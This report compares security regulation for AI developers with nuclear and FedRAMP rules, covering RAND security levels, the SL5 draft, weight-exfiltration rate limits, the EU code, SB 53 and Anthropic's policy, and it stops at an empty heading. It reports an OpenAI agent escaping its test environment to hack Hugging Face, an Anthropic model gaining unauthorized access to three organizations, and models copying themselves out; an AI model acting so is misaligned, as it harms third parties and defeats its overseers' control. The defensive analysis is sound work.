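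The replacement, FedRAMP 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. It has 46 Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should be able to do. The drop from 323 controls to 46 indicators exaggerates the reduction, partly because FedRAMP moved ten earlier indicators into separate rules, on subjects such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Many indicators are also broad. For example, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links 52 controls and enhancements in the old catalog to the indicator that limits users and devices to the resources they need.

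The larger change is in the evidence a company keeps. A Security Decision Record, readable by both people and software, now replaces the old plan. Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), the company must explain how it measures each indicator and show that the measurements are accurate. For a service in Class C, roughly the old moderate level, it must also include up to a year of daily figures, where it has them. In October, FedRAMP made these figures a recommendation instead of a requirement for Class B, the old low level.

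FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) separates evidence that a measure exists from evidence that it works. A company that claims its firewall blocks unwanted traffic must first show that the blocking rules are in place and then that the firewall blocks the traffic. Independent assessors repeat both checks at least once a year for Class C, and FedRAMP tells them not to rely on documents or screenshots. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, mainly confirm that a plant has analyzed how effective its controls are.

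The program is still small. FedRAMP received 26 complete applications in the first pilot but reviewed only 13 during it (FedRAMP, *20x Phase 1 Recap*). A second pilot, at the moderate level, produced 14 qualifying applications and its first approvals in March 2026 (FedRAMP 2026). The permanent rules came out in June, and Classes B and C opened on August 31 (Schellman 2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, then became the first to earn a full Class C certification (Will 2026). In early November, there were also seven certifications in the entry-level Class A, and about 14 services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had pilot certifications in Class C. Nearly 100 more products, some of them Anthropic's, were in the process. No service had yet been certified in Class D, the old high level. On December 1, FedRAMP announced plans to close out the remaining certifications under the old route.

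### Failed logins under the old and new rules

The account lockout requirement, which the NRC took from the same catalog, shows how a requirement changes. The old version, in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, has blanks that each company fills in. A typical plan might commit the company to locking an account for 30 minutes after five failed logins within 15 minutes, and an assessor can check the setting.

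None of the new indicators mentions failed logins. In FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026), the old control is one of 20 linked to a broader indicator, which requires the company to disable or otherwise secure privileged accounts in response to suspicious activity. To demonstrate this, the company might report each day how many alerts involved administrators' accounts and how many of those accounts its software disabled within five minutes. An assessor could check the claim by using a test account suspiciously and timing the response.

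This protects the most powerful accounts better, because an intruder with a stolen password can log in on the first attempt without triggering a lockout. But the indicator doesn't cover ordinary users, so it doesn't require any response if someone repeatedly guesses at an ordinary user's password. Another indicator reduces that risk by calling for login without passwords where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords and a second proof of identity that resists phishing. The company has to decide for itself whether the combination is sufficient. FedRAMP also doesn't specify an acceptable response time, whether five minutes or five hours.

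### Outcomes or shorter controls

FedRAMP argues that controls define the required protections, while its indicators measure whether those protections work. It says it is "intentionally vague" about what companies should do because cloud services differ, and it rarely sets numerical targets. Instead, it expects companies to compete for agencies' business by publishing better measurements than their rivals.

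The indicators are mostly shorter controls. More than half require a company to keep reviewing something, such as its training, its logs or its executives' support for security. Others name a method, such as central logging that resists tampering. The indicator on recovery comes closest to requiring an outcome, because the company must keep testing whether it can meet its own objectives for recovering from an incident. A regulator could turn this into a performance requirement by setting a maximum recovery time. None of the 46 indicators is linked to the catalog's control on penetration testing, although FedRAMP also has rules outside the indicators.

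The indicators have the flexibility and measurable parameters in the NRC's 1999 definition of a performance-based requirement, but they lack the objective criteria. A company that takes five hours to disable a hijacked account can satisfy the wording by reporting that time accurately. It might lose business to competitors, but only if agencies have staff who can interpret the figures and rival companies measure the same thing. Each company chooses its own measurements, and some will choose flattering ones, such as a large count of blocked connections, which gives no information about the connections that got through.

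Daily measurements are still an improvement over a written plan, because they can show that a protection has recently stopped working, whereas the plan describes the system only as it was when the plan was written. A regulator could keep its existing list of controls and get much of this benefit by requiring the same kind of evidence for them.

### The case for a list as a floor

Many organizations have weaknesses that can be found without an elaborate attack scenario. The 15 organizations in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* commonly began with unmanaged devices, too much privileged access in a few hands, and poor logs. A list of required controls makes a company deal with these problems even if nobody there could write a convincing security argument. It also prevents a company from using such an argument to avoid basic precautions.

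Lists are also much easier to audit. Someone who couldn't plan an intrusion can still check whether a company has 90 days of logs. This matters most when a rule covers many organizations, as the card standard does, because there aren't enough skilled testers to attack every shop that takes credit cards.

A common list of controls lets a buyer compare two suppliers and gives courts something definite to apply. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from data-breach liability if they adopt appropriate controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A judge can decide more easily whether a company adopted a framework than whether its security was good enough. But a company may earn this protection and still have the kinds of gaps that Stevens and colleagues found.

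FedRAMP's entry-level Class A already uses a list as a minimum requirement. According to FedRAMP, a company seeking Class A can rely on an audit under another security framework, whereas Class B and Class C require an independent assessment of all the indicators. This order is sensible because a company can show that it has the basics before anyone spends time measuring how well they work.

A minimum standard is less useful if meeting it takes up all the effort. One organization in the audit study assigned a tenth of its workforce to compliance, and New York's compliance team spent about four months preparing for a single tax-data inspection. Some rules also penalize companies for doing more. The card standard adds audit checks for businesses that use automated monitoring of wireless devices, so a business can avoid those checks by not using such monitoring. Grid companies could be fined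 for violations they found and reported themselves.

Stevens and colleagues recommended limited protection from penalties for organizations that go beyond the minimum or publish what they learn from security problems. They also proposed a third category, between compliant and noncompliant, for old equipment that no one can yet secure properly. Owners would not be fined for such equipment, but auditors would record that it is insecure and needs further precautions. The NRC's older guidance has no such category.

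## Security levels and control lists proposed for AI developers

FedRAMP mainly protects the government's data on a company's cloud service. AI developers also have to protect their models, especially the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, for far less than it cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing 750 words with a stolen model would cost less than half a cent.

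A defender can do less about theft than about sabotage. If a nuclear plant's staff find an intruder in time, they can shut down the reactor, clean the affected computers and restart. An AI developer that finds an intruder the day after the weights were stolen can close the route, but it can't get the copy back or control what the thief does with it. It may never discover the theft, because the original weights still work. Reactor designers can also sometimes show that physics limits the harm whatever an attacker does, and section 73.110 exempts equipment on that basis. Nothing comparable limits the harm from a stolen model, so the developer has to prevent the theft or interrupt it before the thief gets a useful part of the weights out.

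Foreign governments are the main concern. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, argue that states have strong incentives to steal models that can automate AI research, or to stop rivals from getting them. If an AI developer had the nuclear industry's exemption for attacks by foreign states, it could ignore its most capable attackers.

Besides stealing a model's weights, an intruder could tamper with them or poison the data that the next model learns from. Attackers also want "algorithmic insights", such as a more efficient way to train a model. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A researcher can reveal such an insight in a conversation, so protecting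 it depends largely on limiting how many people know all of it.

### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and identified 38 attack vectors, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to stop each class:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some of the added measures |
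|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, expert red team, two independent layers of defense |
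| SL4 | Standard state operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, staged theft attempts, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A layer is "independent" if it should hold even when every other layer fails. Systems at the first four levels should "likely" stop their attackers, but the goal at SL5, the top level, is only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops most of its attackers.

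To assign measures to security levels, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. The experts gave a crime syndicate a 20 to 40 percent chance of getting into a network with no outside connections, and a top-priority state operation a 60 to 80 percent chance. RAND generally assigned each measure to the lowest level whose attacker had a better than 20 percent chance of success.

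These estimates assume the target has only SL1 defenses, plus any specific defense the attack has to overcome. They help a developer decide which attacks to worry about, but they don't measure how well the recommended measures work together. RAND relied on interviews and published cases and did not test the five sets of measures against attackers.

The 20 percent cutoff also matters more when attackers try repeatedly. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year. If ten of these operations targeted one developer and each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40 percent.

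### Illustrations or requirements

RAND intended the measures to inform security teams' decisions, not replace those decisions, and described the measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." When it referred to an outside standard, such as FedRAMP High at SL4, it added that a developer does not need to get certified.

RAND's wording is sometimes stricter, however. RAND also called the measures the estimated minimum for a system that meets a level's goal, and from SL2 upward the first item on each list is that the organization has implemented all the controls of the levels below. The most sensible reading is that each level is defined by the attacker it must stop, and the measures are an expert estimate of what that takes. A company that claims "SL3 security" could therefore mean that it has installed the SL3 measures or that it can stop a crime syndicate, and a customer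 or regulator should ask which. In nuclear regulation, voluntary guidance became binding once plants copied it into their approved plans. RAND's measures could also become binding if a law or contract simply required "SL3".

The recommendations are least certain at the highest security levels, which address the most dangerous attackers. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND suggested that only 20 people should be able to copy the weights at SL3, but some experts considered large cuts in access unnecessary or impractical.

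### How the attacker classes compare with the design basis threat

RAND's classes describe a cyber attacker in much more detail than the public version of the nuclear design basis threat. They specify the attacker's people, time, money and existing access, so a security team can ask whether a defense would last three months or a year. They also include state attackers.

However, the armed attackers described in nuclear regulation are easier to simulate than the most capable attackers RAND describes. The NRC can equip a mock attack force, but nobody can hire 1,000 testers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Simulating an attack by a crime syndicate is feasible, and at SL3 RAND recommends testing with a well-funded outside red team that is given the system's design, its code and an employee's login.

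The NRC chooses the attacker that a plant must be ready for, whereas RAND describes five and leaves the choice to the developer or to policymakers. Leaving this open is reasonable for a research organization, since models differ in how much harm a thief could do with them, but a developer that makes the choice itself has a financial reason to prepare for a weak attacker.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

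NIST is adapting its catalog, SP 800-53, for AI through "overlays", each a set of changes to the catalog for a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five use cases, four for organizations that use or adapt AI and one for developers.

Progress has been slow. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, and asked for feedback on the selected controls. NIST renamed the project on October 20 because an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The developer overlay was still only a proposed use case.

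NIST first considers how an organization uses AI and which parts need protection, such as training data or weights, and then selects controls from the catalog. For developers, NIST (2025) suggested mapping the catalog's controls to two documents, one on secure development practices and one on the misuse of powerful models.

The project page describes the goal as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability but doesn't specify an attacker, so a developer couldn't tell from it whether the controls should stop an amateur or an intelligence service. The same controls might be listed in both cases, but they would have to be much stronger to stop an intelligence service. There is also no developer overlay to test yet.

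### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Task Force's draft standard to defend against what RAND classifies as top-priority state operations. The task force is a nonprofit group that started work in March 2025. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026. The web edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on June 4, is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls.

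Thiergart and colleagues chose controls that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, secure chips and a vetted workforce. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft is another overlay on SP 800-53, and it leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would need. A separate prototype, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, is based on the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information, with some controls added or changed.

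Under the draft, a developer keeps its most important models in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connections. Only approved, digitally signed code may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Links between sites need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. They also think the best available screening for poisoned data isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a developer could install every control and still be vulnerable to poisoning. Commercial AI chips don't yet meet the draft's requirements. For example, their makers don't claim to protect against physical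 attacks.

The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, but leaves specific countermeasures to later versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* raises the same concern about powerful models that companies use internally.

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether the controls would stop the kind of attacker they were designed against. The draft does include NIST's control on preventing "exfiltration", the unauthorized removal of data, which requires organizations to run exfiltration tests. But the control leaves the frequency of those tests blank, and Thiergart and colleagues don't specify it or define what counts as passing.

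### Limiting how fast weights can leave

Suppose a developer keeps a one-terabyte model in a data center and limits all outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole model out would take about 116 days:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 10,000,000 seconds

The limit holds even if an intruder controls every server and nobody has noticed, as long as hardware outside the intruder's reach enforces it. The developer's duty could take three forms:

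| Form | Requirement | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Limit all outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second in hardware | Other routes, compressed copies, patient attackers |
| Result | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million must not obtain a usable copy | Nobody can observe success directly, and the developer gets no guidance |
| Test | Testers with an employee's login have 30 days to send out a dummy file the size of the model, and staff must stop them before 1 percent has left | Slow leaks, and attackers more skilled than the testers |

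The control is easy to inspect, but 116 days is well within the year that RAND allots to a standard state operation. The thief might also need only a compressed copy, because RAND notes that models can still work fairly well with four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is 250 gigabytes and would take 29 days to transfer out. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the original, which cuts the time to less than 12 days.

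A tighter limit helps but makes the model harder to use. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which for this model is 1.6 kilobytes a second. If a chatbot writes 40 words a second at six bytes a word, the 100-kilobyte limit allows about 400 conversations at once, and the tighter one allows six or seven. Compression would improve these figures, but not enough for a service with millions of users. This may help explain why some of RAND's experts thought rate limits extremely useful while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues partly answer this problem because they mainly consider companies that use their best models internally. Such a company can process the results inside the enclave and send out only what it needs.

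Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive or stealing a second copy from a less secure building. It also does very little to protect algorithmic insights, because a page describing a new training method could still be sent out in a fraction of a second.

**The result** names an attacker and covers all these ways of stealing the weights, so the developer can't satisfy it by blocking only one. But as at nuclear plants, a record without known incidents doesn't show that the defenses work. "Usable" also needs a definition. RAND warns that for some model designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

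**The test** measures whether staff find and stop a transfer of model weights before 1 percent of the model gets out. At 100 kilobytes a second, that 1 percent, or 10 gigabytes, takes about 28 hours to transfer. Under RAND's tighter limit, it would take 73 days. The test can use random numbers instead of real weights, so no weights leak if the testers succeed. RAND already recommends two such exercises at SL4. In one, software inside the protected network tries to copy itself out. In the other, a team starts at the server and looks for ways to remove data.

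A developer could pass this test and still lose its model slowly. An intruder who sends out one kilobyte a second would remove 2.6 gigabytes in 30 days, which is below the 1 percent threshold. Removing a copy compressed to 100 gigabytes at that rate would take a little over three years. Most criminals wouldn't wait that long, but a state running a top-priority operation might. Staff would also need to look for small, steady transfers over several years of records, which a month-long exercise can't test.

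### How quickly the lists and attackers age

RAND marked seven attack vectors, including social engineering and password cracking, as ones that could change very rapidly. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, which looks like a serious omission in 2026 because AI models now find such flaws themselves.

In 2024, the experts gave an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, and a crime syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance. An amateur with an AI model as good at this as a syndicate would have the syndicate's chance, at least for this part of the attack. Some countermeasures that RAND reserved for SL2 and above would then belong in SL1. Nevo, who led the work on the 2024 levels, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources.

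Some controls become outdated faster than others. At SL3, RAND gives employees' devices two days to install critical security updates and production systems seven. An update can reveal the flaw it repairs, so if an AI model can turn it into a working attack within hours, a production system may be exposed for most of a week. A hardware limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on flawless software, so the discovery of more software flaws won't weaken it much, but it becomes less effective if smaller models become more capable. If a later model of 100 gigabytes can do what a one-terabyte model does today, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second delays its theft by less than 12 days. RAND acknowledged that rate limits might stop being practical if much smaller models became dangerous.

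The attacker descriptions go out of date more slowly. The work of ten experienced professionals over several months is still roughly the same amount of hacking, and a system that could withstand it in 2024 should withstand it now. But more people can now mount an attack of that strength, perhaps including one person with a team of AI agents. A developer that chose SL3 because few criminals could mount such an attack should expect many more of these attacks and may need a higher level. The description of the top class stays partly current because it defines those attackers as years ahead of public knowledge.

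Nuclear regulators have revised their control lists and attacker descriptions much more slowly than AI is changing. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a response to Anthropic's Mythos model, calls on the White House and federal agencies to speed up work on technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Regulators could also tie revisions to evidence. For example, if an AI system with a $1,000 budget completed an attack that RAND had rated unlikely for an amateur, the responsible agency would have to review the affected controls within a month.

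### A design basis threat for AI developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) comes close to proposing a design basis threat for AI. It studies seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and outlines four ways to govern AI developers' security. Under the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet both prescriptive and outcome-based rules, including goals for protection against state attackers. The government would check compliance through audits, inspections and its own penetration tests.

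They expect this approach to give the most security but impose the largest burden. Their lighter options are authorization for companies that sell to the government, certification by an industry group, and voluntary cooperation. A voluntary program would struggle to enforce a demanding description of the attackers that developers must defend against, because developers could leave, and an industry group might weaken its standards to keep them.

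RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A legal duty to stop the strongest state operations would therefore make every developer noncompliant from the start. The law could instead require companies to stop a standard state operation by a set date, and make the government responsible for helping with anything stronger, for example by vetting staff and sharing intelligence about attackers.

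Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow innovation, shut out small firms and hurt American competitiveness. Applying the rules only to models that would be dangerous if stolen would spare most small firms. A small company that trains such a model would still have to comply, because a thief could do as much harm with its model as with one from a large company.

The hardest objection to answer is that a regulator may end up certifying companies on the basis of a list anyway, if experts can't agree on which measures would stop a state operation and testers can't fully imitate one. The attacker description would then add little more than the words "high assurance" add to the nuclear rule. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing the parts of an attack that it can stage. For example, it could give testers access that a state might take a year to acquire, such as an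 administrator's login or a device already inside the data center, and measure how much data they remove before staff stop them. This would show how much a state could take once inside, though not whether the company can keep it out.

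## What laws and company policies ask of AI developers' security

None of the main laws on AI developers' security specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop. The European Union's rules come closest to the nuclear model because they supplement a short legal duty with a list of controls, but they let each developer decide which attackers to defend against. California and New York mainly require developers to publish a plan and follow it. The largest developers also have their own security policies, which they can rewrite.

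### The EU's list and the goal above it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

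The arrangement closely resembles the one for nuclear plants:

| Nuclear plants | AI developers in the EU | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Section 73.54 | Article 55 of the AI Act | Article 55 has much less detail |
| Design basis threat | "Security Goal" | The NRC chooses a plant's attacker, but a developer chooses its own |
| Regulatory Guide 5.71, with 147 controls | Appendix 4 of the code, with 25 | Each EU control has its own objective |
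| Cyber security plan | A company-wide framework and a report on each model | The NRC approves the plan, which then binds the plant; the EU's AI Office receives the documents but doesn't approve them |

Following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, just as working through a list of controls at a nuclear plant is not enough to show compliance.

Measure 6.1 requires a developer to set a Security Goal that names the "threat actors" its defenses should stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", in light of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. The list doesn't name foreign governments. A company whose model could automate AI research would struggle to justify excluding intelligence services, but the wording leaves that judgment to the company. The measure also doesn't require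 the company to specify the attacker's skill, budget or time, as RAND's security levels do, so an "insider" could be a careless contractor or an administrator who has planned a theft for a year.

The 25 controls fall into five groups. Four are general precautions such as software updates, six protect stored weights, four restrict access to weights in use, four deal with insiders, and seven check that the rest work. Only two set a numerical requirement. One requires encryption with at least 256-bit security, and the other requires the company to review who has access to the weights at least every six months.

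A developer may replace any listed control with an alternative that achieves the same objective. This is better than the equivalent provision in the NRC's guide, which compares an alternative with the listed control, even if that control is weak. But the objectives vary in strength. Seven of the 25 are to prevent something, such as unauthorized copying of weights to unmanaged devices, while eight are only to reduce a risk, which almost any precaution does.

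For example, one objective is to reduce the risk that someone extracts the weights, and the suggested means include limiting how fast data can leave. A thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second, or in about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Both limits reduce the risk, so both arguably meet the objective. The slower limit is clearly better if the Security Goal includes criminals who can stay in a network for weeks, but if the goal just mentions "criminals", the developer has no basis for choosing. How much the list requires therefore depends on the goal the developer writes.

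### Testing under the code

The code requires developers to obtain assurance that their controls meet the Security Goal. The methods it lists include "frequent red-teaming", rewards for outsiders who report software flaws, and tests of employees' integrity. This is more testing than the NRC's list calls for. However, the code sets no testing interval or pass mark, and it doesn't require the red team to imitate the attackers described in the goal, although that would be the obvious way to test whether the controls meet it.

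The code's requirement for outside review is weaker still. It calls for independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company needs it only if it decides that its own staff aren't good enough. The companies with the most valuable models are probably the least likely to decide that. A promise of "frequent" testing would also be much harder to enforce than Sellafield Ltd's promise of an annual test, so the AI Office should press companies to name dates and testers in their frameworks.

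In its report on each model, the company must describe its goal, its controls and any alternatives, and include any available reports from outside security reviewers. It must also explain how the controls meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. For its most capable models, the company usually updates the report at least every six months. The office therefore sees far more than the public does, and can compare the goals that companies set for themselves.

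A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This resembles the first tier of analysis under section 73.110, which also exempts targets whose loss would do little extra harm. The exemption is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at a particular task, such as designing viruses, and the code doesn't explain how to compare models in that case.

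The experts who led the drafting expected the list to become outdated. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The NRC took 13 years to first revise its guide, so a two-year cycle would be a great improvement, though still slow for AI.

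### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with €20 billion in sales, the limit would be €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than the £332,500 fine Sellafield paid.

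None of these powers expressly allows the AI Office to attack the network that holds a model, which is different from evaluating the model itself. The Office will probably have to rely on the tests companies arrange for themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the Office's confidential channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to report that a test never took place.

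The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

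The first serious test of the Act concerns attacks by AI models rather than on them. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office's questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments that the models can't escape.

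*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that a model in internal testing may therefore fall outside the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

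The code has a wider scope, and its signatories commit to protecting a model throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including development. But the code is voluntary, so a company that breaks this commitment has not necessarily broken the Act. Whether the Act also covers development will matter for theft, because a model may be most valuable to a thief in the months before release, when nobody else has anything like it.

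The incidents also exposed a gap in the code's list of security controls. The list includes isolated environments, or "sandboxes", but their stated objective is to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. A model that hacks another company without copying itself out doesn't clearly violate that objective. The code's separate safety commitments cover such behavior more directly, because they address cyber attacks and loss of control.

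### Published plans in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)) and took effect in January 2026. It requires each large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

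According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe the developer's "practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The explicit mention of unreleased weights avoids the European dispute over unreleased models. But the law doesn't specify an attacker to defend against or any controls, and it doesn't require a test. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and protections. A developer that uses none could apparently comply by saying so in the framework.

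The law's force comes mostly from the duty to implement the framework. If a company publishes a promise to hire outside testers every year and doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, much as ONR enforced Sellafield's promise. This creates the same incentive to promise little. According to a California State Senate press release, the sponsors presented SB 53 as a law that "codifies these voluntary commitments". The law makes existing promises enforceable, but each company still decides what to promise. ONR can refuse to approve a vague plan, whereas California has no approval step.

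The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may also redact the published framework to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets and national security. Some redaction is necessary because describing a company's defenses in detail would help attackers. But as a result, the public may learn least about the part of the framework that concerns theft.

The reporting rule has a more surprising gap. A California State Assembly analysis lists theft of model weights among the "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report, but under the enacted text a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers someone has copied its model therefore has no duty under this provision to tell the state until somebody is hurt. The EU code, by contrast, calls for an initial report within five days of discovering a serious breach, including the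 theft of weights. The European approach is better here, because a warning is most useful before anyone has misused the model.

New York's RAISE Act started with a more demanding standard. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required "reasonable" technical, administrative and physical protections against unauthorized access, including access by sophisticated actors. That phrase didn't define sophistication, but it ruled out preparing only for amateurs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and centered it on a published framework. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The act applies from January 1, 2027.

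Illinois may require more outside checking. Huxiu's commentary describes an Illinois AI safety measures act that covers both development and release, and mentions annual third-party audits in state legislation.

Apparently, no federal law yet sets security duties for AI developers or overrides these state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Such a board could set the minimum level of attacker that all AI developers must defend against. No state is well placed to do this because the federal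 government holds most of the information about foreign intelligence services.

### Anthropic's changing standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied a model's protections to its capabilities. The company first activated the policy's third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

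The ASL-3 security standard required protection against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and Anthropic specified what it meant by "most". The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded:

- state programs that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources
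- "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request it

Anthropic added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 of the policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates that version to May 14, eight days before the activation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, criticized the company for weakening the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

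The exclusion is understandable, since an engineer who needs the weights for work is very hard to stop, and Anthropic was unusually open about whom it did not expect to stop. But RAND's SL3 includes employees with sensitive access among the attackers a developer should be able to stop, so ASL-3 fell short of SL3 on this point despite the similar name. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the EU code, which Anthropic signed that July and which requires a Security Goal to cover insider threats.

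Anthropic reported that it had more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Its standard also called for independent testing by expert red teams but let the company choose the schedule.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which apparently remains the basis of its current one. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a company can't meet the highest security levels alone, and RAND likewise holds that SL5 would probably require government help. A separate roadmap lists security goals, such as ambitious research into new forms of protection, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The company also publishes regular risk reports, and outside reviewers examine some of them.

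The new version of Anthropic's policy is more candid than a promise the company might not have kept, but it relies more on public goals and less on conditions the company must meet before it continues. Under SB 53, that could leave the attorney general with fewer specific promises to enforce.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

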